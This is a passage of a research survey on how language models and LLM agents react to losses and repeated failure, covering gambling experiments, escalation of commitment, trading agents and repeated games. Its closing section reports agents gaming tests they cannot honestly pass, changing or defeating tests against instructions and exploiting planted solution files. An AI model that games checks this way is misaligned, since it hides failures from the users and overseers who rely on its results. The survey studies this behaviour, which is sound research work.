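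A matched comparison could isolate the effect of losing, for example by changing a $40 loss in the record to a $40 entry fee. Lee and colleagues report no such comparison.

The researchers did compare free and fixed stakes in three of the models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model either staked a set limit every round or chose any amount up to that limit. When the prompt included all five additions, free stakes led to more bankruptcies at every limit, by an average of 7 points at $10 and 45 points at $70. Much of this gap came from betting more in total. For bankruptcies within the first $100 staked, the gaps were between 4 and 14 points, each within the margin of error.

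The prompt affected bankruptcy as much as the freedom to choose stakes did. With none of the five additions, two of these three models never went bankrupt at any limit. Across four of the six models, the bankruptcy rate with free stakes rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59.0% with all five. In a separate experiment, the prompt included the facts that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. The bankruptcy rate with free stakes then fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to 0% for Gemma-2-9B, and from 82% to 47% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's remaining 47% is harder to attribute to ignorance of the best strategy, because the prompt had stated it.

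Copying from the context explains little of this behaviour. The researchers put an example game in the prompt, in which the player either bet cautiously or kept raising its stakes. The example made a clear difference only to Gemini 2.5 Flash when it could choose its stakes. It went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the example with rising stakes. An arithmetic mistake in the examples made raising stakes look more profitable than it was, so imitation may not explain all of this difference.

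All six models were small or old by late 2026. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models at poker, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100 and left its opponents' chips unchanged. Most models entered fewer hands when they had fewer chips. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Having few chips therefore didn't make these models reckless. But the prompt showed only the current hand, so the models couldn't tell whether they had lost chips earlier, and the experiment didn't test how they react to losses.

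### Setting a target

Lee and colleagues used a second game to test the effect of having models set their own targets. Each round, the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles that each lost 10% of the stake on average. The safest paid 1.8 times the stake half of the time, and the riskiest paid nine times the stake 10% of the time. Asking the model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while telling it to maximize its reward made no difference. Models chose the riskiest gamble in 26% to 32% of decisions without a target and 38% to 42% with one.

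The effect on bankruptcy was 33 points for GPT-4o-mini, 27 for GPT-4.1-mini, 21 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 4 for Llama-3.1-8B and almost zero for Gemma-2-9B.

Taking more risk can be reasonable when an agent has a target. Suppose a player at the slot machine wants to turn $100 into $200. With $10 bets, it succeeds about a quarter of the time, because it plays many rounds and loses an average of 10% of each bet. A single $50 bet has a 30% chance of reaching $200, and a loss still leaves $50 for another try. An agent trying to reach a target in a losing game should therefore make large bets, even though it will go bankrupt more often than an agent that stops at once.

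Raising the target during play is harder to defend, because the agent can no longer use the target to decide when to stop. Counting only goals they stated outright, the models raised their targets in 25% to 37% of games with the goal instruction and almost never without it. In the four models the researchers checked, the pattern remained when they counted only increases made after the model had reached its previous target.

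### What the models wrote about their losses

The models' written reasoning might show which of the four patterns applied. Lee and colleagues searched it for expressions such as "recover", "win back" and "overdue". After a loss, five of the six models used more loss-recovery language when they could choose their stakes than when the stakes were fixed, by 5 to 18 percentage points. Language about patterns and misjudged odds did not shift in a consistent direction, so the search gives little support for either fallacy as a general explanation.

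A word search can also count a model's warning against risky betting as a sign of it. In one of the paper's examples of loss recovery, GPT-4.1-mini wrote that it "might be tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster" and then explained why this was dangerous. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a clearer sign of a fallacy. Its prompt gave the 30% win rate, at which any three rounds have a 34% chance of all being losses, yet it wrote that three losses in a row suggested "a potential cold streak".

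The researchers also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they subtracted the average activity in cautious rounds from the average in rounds where the model bet boldly relative to its balance. Adding this difference to the model's activity during play raised its stakes. Removing it lowered the average stake from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance in Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% in Llama. In Gemma, adding the difference had a somewhat larger effect after a loss than after a win. This could again be arithmetic, because the same number of extra dollars is a larger share of the smaller balance left after a loss.

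### The same model as a rich, middle-income and poor player

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) gave GPT-4.1 one of three identities. The rich player had $10,000 and instructions to preserve wealth, the middle-income player had $500 and aimed for steady growth, and the poor player had $50 and instructions to take calculated risks. Each player could bet for up to 50 rounds without knowing the odds, and winning bets paid double. One machine paid out 50% of the time and another 35%. A third started at 40%, and its odds rose 5 percentage points after each loss, up to 80%.

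The rich player stopped after an average of 1.1 rounds, the middle-income player after 7.8 and the poor player after 37.4. After two or more wins in a row, the middle-income player bet about $30, compared with about $25 after losses. The poor player's bets barely changed. Dubedy interprets the middle-income player's larger bets as a sign of the hot-hand fallacy.

The difference disappears when we measure the bets as shares of the balance. Two $25 wins take the middle-income player from $500 to $550, and $30 is 5.5% of that. Two $25 losses leave $450, and $25 is 5.6% of that. The player may have staked a steady share of its money without any belief about streaks. The slot-machine score had the reverse problem, because it measured shares and so made a constant dollar bet look like a reaction. A study needs both measures, and preferably the model's predicted chance of winning as well.

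Dubedy asked the model to rate each machine's fairness from 0 to 100. The model gave the 50% machine an average of 60 and the 35% machine 54, so it learned little about the odds from its results. The poor player kept betting on all three machines, although the 35% machine lost 30 cents per dollar on average. Its instructions encouraged risk, so it could have kept betting because of them just as easily as because it was losing.

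### Putting more money into a failing project

In the bandit experiments described earlier, models repeated poor choices, but a habit of repetition could explain that without sunk costs. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested escalation of commitment more directly by adapting a classic business exercise for one OpenAI model, o4-mini.

o4-mini played a financial executive who invests $10 million in one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, it learned how that division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. In half of the 2,000 trials, a predecessor had made the first investment instead. In the original human experiment, people gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The table shows how much o4-mini gave to the division that had received the first investment.

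| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.7 million | $14.4 million |
| A predecessor | $5.2 million | $14.2 million |

The model moved money away from choices that had failed, slightly more when the choice had been its own. The prompt said that its job depended on sound judgement, which may explain the small difference. In a second study, o4-mini advised another executive, and in none of 500 trials did it endorse a plan to put more money into a division that had done badly.

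The other two studies appear to show the opposite. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy had the final say and the other only advised. Errors in the reported figures make this result hard to trust. The paper lists the average share given to the consumer products division as 0.992 for equals and 0.462 for the unequal pairs, the same numbers as the escalation rates. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but it is reported as 0.487.

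In the last study, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay, and owned stock options tied to that division. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in over 97% of trials.

That is a poor decision for the company, but sunk costs needn't have caused it. The stock options gave the executive a reason to support the division even if nobody had already spent anything on it. The study also had no version without the personal pressures, so it can't show how much they added. A better test would keep the executive's interests the same and change only the amount already spent. The evidence so far suggests that o4-mini doesn't escalate in a plain investment decision, but that a role with strong personal interests can make it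 favour a failing project.

### Gains and losses in trading

Trading agents see their gains and losses at every step, so they might show the same patterns in a more practical setting. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built simulated stock markets with agents based on fourteen models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each agent started with cash and four shares and traded for 20 rounds with its trading history in context. A share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout.

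Agents were more likely to sell when the latest price was above the average price they had paid, even after the researchers accounted for the agents' price forecasts. In people, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost is called the disposition effect. Keeping a losing investment resembles escalation of commitment, because the investor sticks with a bad purchase.

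However, the original four shares had an assigned purchase price of 14, exactly what a share was worth. An agent that had bought no more shares therefore had a "gain" whenever the market price was above what a share was worth, which is a good reason to sell regardless of what the agent paid. Agents that bought at other prices provide a better test, but the analysis combines both groups.

The agents also forecast that recent price movements would continue. When the latest return was 10 points higher, their forecast for the return over the next ten rounds was about 6 points higher. Such forecasts resemble the hot-hand fallacy, but unlike a slot machine's payouts, a market price depends partly on the other agents' expectations. Prices typically rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, so forecasts of a continued rise were correct for a while. Telling the agents to give less weight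 to recent prices and more to the share's true value made these bubbles smaller.

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of trading in five American stocks with four older models. Each agent traded on either price trends or company accounts, and every ten trading days it reviewed its profit or loss and decided whether to keep that style. The researchers told half of the agents to be loss-averse, that is, to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. These agents were more likely than the others to keep their style after their returns had worsened. This shows that models can act loss-averse when told to, but it isn't evidence that they are loss-averse without the instruction.

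## How past rounds shape play in repeated games

In a repeated game against another player, losing a round can change the odds of the next one because the other player may be reacting too, whereas the odds at a slot machine stay the same after a loss. An agent that cheats its partner may find the partner unwilling to cooperate next time, and an agent whose partner has cheated has some evidence that the partner may cheat again. Reacting to past rounds is therefore rational in such games, but knowing how strongly to react, and for how long, is harder.

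### When retaliation makes sense

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each earns the following points.

| Own choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, they earn 1 point each, compared with 3 each if both cooperate.

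Suppose there is a chance δ of another round after each one, and both players follow a harsh rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who always cooperates expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1−δ) points. A player who defects now gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 50%

At δ = 99%, cooperating earns 300 points on average and defecting earns 104.

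Players need to remember only the last round to carry out this threat. If both cooperate only when both cooperated in the last round, one defection leads to permanent defection, because each round with a defection triggers another. A longer record can still help a player judge whether a defection was a mistake. This matters because permanent retaliation after a mistake lowers both players' payoffs. The table shows what happens after one accidental defection when both players follow the same rule.

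| Rule | What follows | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | Both defect forever | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat (copy the other's last move) | The players take turns defecting | 2.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (3 or 5 points count as a win) | Both defect once, then cooperate again | 3 |

Language models do not seem to follow the threshold closely. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six models a Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 54% and told them the chance of another round. The table shows how often the models cooperated and how often people did in an earlier experiment.

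| Chance of another round | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 33% |
| 50% | 27% | 38% |
| 75% | 38% | 38% |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated at least 98% of the time at every probability, including 0%, where defecting is clearly better. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected, even at 75%. No model cooperated clearly more at 75% than at 50%, although only 75% is above the threshold.

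### Models that do not forgive

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) paired GPT-4 with a program that defected once and otherwise cooperated. After the defection, GPT-4 tended not to cooperate again. The chance that both players cooperated was at most 10% under every version of the prompt except two in which the payoffs were coins. The pattern also held when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, changed the cover story, stated a goal or made the games longer.

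To check whether GPT-4 had failed to see the pattern, Akata and colleagues told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round. This scores the most against a player who never retaliates, because under the payoffs above, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 whenever the other player cooperates.

The same reasoning makes the original result ambiguous, because a model would keep defecting whether it was retaliating for an earlier defection or exploiting a partner that doesn't retaliate. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by pairing the model with a tit-for-tat player, against which returning to cooperation earns a higher total score. The result also comes from GPT-4, which is several generations old.

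### Longer histories and less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how cooperation depends on history length, the number of past rounds an agent can see. Copies of the same model played one another for up to 500 rounds. Before each choice, the model read the rules, a list of recent moves and payoffs, and a statement that another round would follow with 99% probability. The researchers told it to maximize its long-run total payoff and to reason briefly in writing before choosing. They tested seven open-weight models at nine history lengths from 0 to 80, with three runs each.

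They used four games. In the Public Goods Game, each of three players keeps one point or puts it in a pool, which grows by half and is split equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2 to 5 points. If the claims differ, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus 2 points, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus 2. The Trust Game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that only one of the two players can gain by defecting against a cooperator.

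The formula for permanent retaliation gives a threshold for each game.

| Game | Payoff if all cooperate | Best payoff from defecting alone | Payoff if all defect | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 200 | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| Public Goods Game | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 5 | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| Trust Game | 10 | 20 | 4 | 62.5% |

All four thresholds are far below 99%, so the players had good reason to cooperate in every game. Without any history, most models defected more often than not, and one or two rounds of history usually raised cooperation sharply. With longer histories, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows the cooperation rate for six of these 18, followed by one combination where cooperation did not decline.

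| Model and game | Length 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3% | 83% | 93% | 99% | 58% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0% | 100% | 51% | 47% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 26% | 98% | 89% | 50% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, Public Goods | 4% | 90% | 83% | 71% | 63% | 46% |
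| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 15% | 22% | 38% | 40% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between lengths 2 and 80, the 18 declines in cooperation ranged from 3 to 85 percentage points, and 15 exceeded 20. Six of the seven models cooperated less in the Trust Game, five in each of the Public Goods Game and the Traveler's Dilemma, and only two in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The thresholds don't explain this pattern, since the Traveler's Dilemma has the lowest threshold and the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same threshold as the Public Goods Game.

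Some of the largest drops in cooperation came with short histories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92.1% with two rounds of history to 36.2% with five, then reached 20.6% with 80. Five rounds take only a few lines to list, so difficulty with long texts can't explain most of that decline.

Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that a long history keeps both in the model's context for many rounds. The resulting run of defections then encourages more, much as recorded mistakes did in the work on self-conditioning. The models' written reasoning offers some support for this. When Gemma-3-12B could see two past rounds, it switched back to cooperation to break a cycle of defection. When it could see 80, it wrote that the other player always defected and chose to do the same.

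GPT-OSS-20B reached a similar dead end in the Public Goods Game. At length 20, its rule was to contribute only after both other players had contributed in the same round. If all three copies follow that rule, nobody can restart cooperation.

The decline also reduced the agents' payoffs. Gemma-3-12B earned an average of 8.59 points per round in the Trust Game at length 2 and 5.19 at length 80. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people also cooperated less when they had a very long memory.

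### Wider differences between runs

Long histories often made play less predictable as well as less cooperative. In the Public Goods Game, the standard deviation of Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate across runs rose from 0.2 percentage points at a history length of 2 to 24.0 at a length of 80. For GPT-OSS-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it rose from 1.8 to 15.1 points.

In one extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 34.2% of rounds in the Traveler's Dilemma at length 40, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. That is about what we would expect if it cooperated in almost every round of one run and almost none of the other two. A chance event early in a run may have determined which pattern the run followed. An agent can therefore be rigid within each run and still behave very differently from one run to the next.

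These standard deviations are rough because each setting was run only three times. The spread narrowed rather than widened for Gemma-3-12B in the Trust Game, where cooperation fell to 9.5% and left little room for variation.

### Is the content of the history responsible?

A longer history contains more text as well as more defections. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds in the Trust Game but replaced the older rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. When only the latest two rounds were real, cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested. It rose less when more real rounds remained. Length alone therefore can't explain the collapse, though it may contribute.

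The test also doesn't show that the models overreacted to the real history. A record of 78 cooperative rounds is good evidence that a partner will cooperate, so a sensible player should respond to it. A test of overreaction would need a partner with a known strategy, so that the experimenter could calculate the best reply to each history.

Another experiment showed players in the same game different numbers of past rounds. In the Trust Game, an agent that saw two rounds cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points more often than a partner that saw 80. However, the agent that saw two rounds was always the first player, and the two roles have different payoffs, so the roles may explain part of the gap. The Public Goods Game avoids this problem because all players have the same payoffs. In that game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw two rounds contributed 33 points more often than the two copies it played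 with, which saw 80.

### Removing the written reasoning

The researchers also ran the games with models that gave only their choice. At length 80, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of Trust Game rounds without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. In the Traveler's Dilemma, cooperation fell from 85.2% without reasoning to 8.0% with it for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and from 100% to 35.3% for Gemma-3-12B. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning often makes the decline worse, perhaps because it lets a model list past defections and justify retaliation.

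These examples were chosen because they show each model's largest difference. Across all 28 combinations at length 80, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven. For GPT-OSS-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell by 71.5 points between lengths 2 and 80 both with reasoning and without it (from 96.8% to 25.3% without). This is possibly because GPT-OSS models learn in training to reason before they answer, so an instruction to give only the choice may not stop them from reasoning.

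More cooperation doesn't mean better judgement. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B contributed in the Public Goods Game only at a history length of 3, where it did so 79% of the time. There is no obvious strategic reason for that jump. Several other models' results without reasoning also moved close to their results with reasoning at length 3, so those runs may contain an error.

### Training a model to look ahead

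For the third test, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning from the Public Goods Game. They selected examples that discussed long-term consequences, regardless of the final choice. The table shows cooperation at length 80.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public Goods Game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
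| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

The gains in the last three games are notable because the training examples came only from the first game. The model can't have just memorized a label, because the cooperative option in the Traveler's Dilemma has a different label.

However, 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned a general preference for cooperating, which would also carry over to other games. Training another copy on cooperative examples without forward-looking reasoning would help separate the two explanations, as would pairing the trained model with a constant defector. A model that looks ahead should stop cooperating, whereas one with a fixed preference would continue and get the worst payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma every round.

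The training did not stabilize play in every setting. In the Traveler's Dilemma at lengths 5, 20 and 40, 12% to 25% of runs still collapsed into defection.

### Suspicion or a loss of cooperative intent

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker forward-looking intent, not growing suspicion. They base this on counts of suspicious words (such as "betray" and "risk") and cooperative words (such as "trust" and "mutual") in the models' reasoning. The suspicion ratio is the suspicious share of all the words counted. The table shows two of the five models at history lengths 2 and 80.

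| Words per 1,000 | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious words | 14.4 → 12.9 | 11.2 → 10.7 |
| Cooperative words | 35.6 → 15.3 | 42.0 → 37.9 |
| Suspicion ratio | 0.29 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.25 |

The ratio of suspicious to cooperative words rose in all five models because cooperative words became rarer, while suspicious words didn't become much more common. These counts are a weak reason to dismiss suspicion as a cause, because it still became more prominent relative to cooperation. They are equally weak evidence for the alternative, since a model that has decided to defect will write less about mutual benefit.

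Another count compares forward-looking words with words about risk and past behaviour. With a history of 80 rounds, forward-looking words made up 50% of the two groups combined where cooperation held and 34% where it declined, across the combinations tested. But the words about past behaviour include "consistently" and "pattern", which also fit steady cooperation. Llama-4-Scout, for example, used "consistently" to describe 80 rounds of mutual cooperation. A more direct measure of retaliation would be the share of defections that a model answers with another defection at each history length.

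### Rock-paper-scissors

Players can't cooperate in rock-paper-scissors because one player's win is the other's loss. A player who expects a skilled opponent should choose at random, but if the opponent has habits, the player should learn them. The game therefore tests whether a model uses past rounds to predict the other player or just reacts to the last result.

Zheng and colleagues had their six models play one another for 50 rounds at a time. The last result had a statistically clear effect on the next move in 63 of 126 model records (50%), compared with 36 of 90 people (40%). The models only partly followed win-stay, lose-shift. They usually changed their move after a loss, but Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 also tended to change after a win.

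After a loss, the models mostly switched to the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. For example, a model that lost with rock against paper would usually play scissors next. GPT-4o and o1 did this after more than 70% of losses. This works well against an opponent who repeats winning moves, but an opponent who notices the pattern can exploit it.

The researchers tested this with two simple programs. After a win, the first program repeated its move 80% of the time, while the second switched 80% of the time to the move that its winning move beats, for example from paper to rock. A model that loses to paper and then plays scissors will usually beat the first program and lose to the second. The table shows the model's wins minus the program's wins, on average.

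| Opponent | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Usually repeats a winning move | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Usually changes a winning move | +6.4 | −6.4 |

People adapted to the second program by repeating their own winning moves more often, while the models hardly changed their play. DeepSeek-R1 finished an average of 20 wins behind the program, and only Claude 3.7 finished ahead, by a small margin. Each model played only three games against each program, so the individual scores are uncertain.

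Newer models did much better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people in games of 300 rounds against 15 programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against programs with fixed habits. The models detected these habits sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. Neither people nor models could exploit the most complex of these programs.

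Wang and colleagues searched automatically for short programs that predicted each player's next move, to describe how the player used the record of past rounds. The program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also tracked which move usually followed which, and the one for GPT-5.1 used a still more detailed record. All but the GPT-5.1 program included a tendency to repeat the last choice, like the perseveration in the bandit experiments. These rules fit the players' behaviour, but the models may compute their choices in some other way.

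The fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, won less often as the rock-paper-scissors game went on. In *The Memory Curse*, it cooperated less with longer histories in three of the four games. Rock-paper-scissors involves no trust, so the model may also have more general trouble using a growing history.

### How the harness presents the history

The same past rounds can be presented to agents in different ways. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) tested eight formats for this history with 18 GPT-4o agents that chose routes through a road network for 40 rounds. The history was either a full chat or a summary, showed either payoffs or regret, and included either the agent's own choices or everyone's.

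Regret is how much more an agent would have earned on the best route, given what the others did. In one example, 17 agents crowded onto one road and earned 20 points each. Any one of them would have earned 170 on the other road, so each had a regret of 150. An agent that sees only its payoff can tell that the round went badly, but it needs the regret to know how much better another choice would have been.

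In the first network, two roads were equally good, so the best result was an even split. With full chats, only about 15% of agents were on the emptier road in an average round, compared with about 40% with summaries. Large groups of agents seem to have moved together from the crowded road to the emptier one, which then became crowded. Lose-shift can make everyone worse off when all agents use it at once.

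The second network added a link between the roads. An agent using the link did at least as well as it would have on either road, whatever the others did. The table shows how many of the 18 agents used the link on average.

| What the history showed | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
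| Regret and own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Summaries, regret and less information about others all moved the agents closer to the theoretical prediction that all 18 would use the link, and led them to change routes less often. In an earlier experiment with people, an average of 14.8 used it.

Play closer to the prediction can be worse for the group. When every agent used the link, each lost 360 points per journey, compared with 300 if they had all ignored it and split evenly between the two roads. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice that made sense for each agent left them all worse off.

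The full chats also included the agent's own earlier reasoning, so we can't tell whether the summaries helped because they were shorter and clearer or because they left out that reasoning. An agent that is given its regret also doesn't have to calculate for itself what another choice would have earned.

The order of past outcomes can matter too. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 50 GPT-5 agents predict how many of them would join an activity whose value to each agent grew with the number of participants. The price changed over six rounds, and the researchers presented the same prices in different orders. A history of steady rises or falls helped the agents coordinate, while an up-and-down history made their predictions diverge. Up-and-down sequences are harder to extrapolate, so the poorer coordination doesn't necessarily mean the agents misread the history.

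### From observation to belief to action

A model that responds badly to past rounds may have misunderstood the other player, or it may have understood and still chosen the wrong action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) distinguished these two failures by examining the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B. In their simplest game, the model repeatedly chose between actions A and B, and its opponent chose A with a fixed but hidden probability.

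The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to estimate the opponent's strategy, and they also asked the model directly. The probe was more accurate than the model's answer in four of five tests, which covered three kinds of game. In those four tests, the model's internal activity therefore contained better information about the opponent than its answer did.

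After Llama 3.1 70B had played several rounds, a probe could recover the opponent's first and latest actions most easily from the model's internal activity, and those in the middle least easily. An early defection could therefore remain prominent, although information that a probe can recover easily may not influence the model's choice much.

The models also responded less well to new evidence as the games went on. Suppose there are two types of opponent, one that plays A 80% of the time and one that plays it 40% of the time. Each A should double the odds that the opponent is the 80% type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. In the two-action games, the correlation between the models' changes in belief and the correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Llama's changes were about the right size at first but later too small. An agent with this weakness might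 be slow to notice that a hostile partner had started to cooperate.

The step from belief to action was even weaker. Choosing the best reply to the belief the probe recovered would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice, and acting on its internal belief would have achieved almost all of the rest. The conclusion held when Sobotka and colleagues considered only each model's most likely action. This check matters because a model that gives any probability to the worse action automatically earns less on average than one that never chooses it.

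Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. The models often gave the best action a probability above 90% when its label was A, but a much lower one when it was B. Writing the recovered belief about the opponent into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

In these games, the models had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed when the model had two actions to choose from, but reappeared when it had three.

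## Cheating, giving up and breaking down after repeated failure

An agent can run out of honest ways to complete a task. If the tests for its program contradict each other, for example, every attempt adds another failure to the context. The agent may then repeat itself, abandon the task, lose coherence or cheat. Cheating, also called reward hacking, means satisfying the test or score without doing what the task asked. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, call an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with one evolving understanding of the goal and the plan. An incoherent agent drifts, forgets its commitments or contradicts itself.

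Giving up is sometimes correct. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible, and each attempt at any other task has a 50% chance of success. After three failures, the chance that the task is impossible is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5³), or 47%. After five failures, it is 78%. At some point the agent should stop and report the problem to the user. Cheating would hide it.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

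Cheating is hard to measure on ordinary programming tasks because a program that passes the tests may not be an honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the written task. It alters 349 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and 103 hard algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of a single test so that, for example, a function that should return 4 has to return 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy that requires a different result.

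An agent can pass these tests only by violating the task description, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. Agents had instructions not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off algorithm problems. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

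Allowing several submissions and reporting each failure raised cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks slightly, from 33% to 38% averaged over the models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat once honest attempts have failed. But extra submissions also give an agent more opportunities to cheat. A constant chance of cheating of just under 1% on each of nine further submissions would produce the same rise. The agents could also run the tests themselves before submitting, so even the runs with one submission may have contained failures. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of a failure in context.

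Giving agents an explicit way to give up had a much larger effect. When they could end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The usual harness kept prompting agents to try again, so some of the cheating may have happened because they had no accepted way to stop.

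The wording of the instructions mattered even more. On the conflicting algorithm problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of runs under a loose prompt and in 1% under the strictest one. o3's rate fell from more than 85% to 33%.

### Harder games and planted shortcuts

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studied cheating in games that a model could win honestly. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played text versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. They could also browse files in which the researchers had planted a hidden solution and a bug in the game's code. A program recorded every use of these shortcuts. Most models cheated more often as the games became harder.

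Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more cheating on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy. The two results are compatible because a harder game lowers the chance of winning honestly, whereas contradictory tests reduce it to zero however hard the original task was. An agent may also need to understand a complicated program before it can find a way to cheat.

Difficulty may lead a model to look for a shortcut even before it has failed, though. For example, a model can identify a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with many disks as hard from the start.

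In a longer test, three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row with all their earlier games in context. They often played several games, with both wins and losses, before they first cheated. After that they almost always cheated again. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour addictive, but a simpler explanation is that once a model has found the hidden solution, its context still shows where to look. An experiment could test this by moving the solution file between games.

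Threatening to replace the models if they lost barely changed the overall rate of cheating, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under such prompts. If something like pressure leads to cheating, telling a model that the stakes are high doesn't reliably create that pressure.

### Finding and steering an internal direction

A transcript doesn't always show what led an agent to act as it did, so two groups have looked inside models for a state that builds up as failures accumulate.

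When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, usually several thousand long. To find a pattern that corresponds to some property of a text, researchers run many texts with the property and many without it through the model. They average the activations for each set and subtract:

v = average with the property − average without it

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The projection of new activations onto v measures how far they point in that direction. Suppose the list has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and v = (0, 1). The length of h is 5 and its projection is 4, or 80% of its length. With thousands of numbers in the list, the projection is usually a much smaller share of the length.

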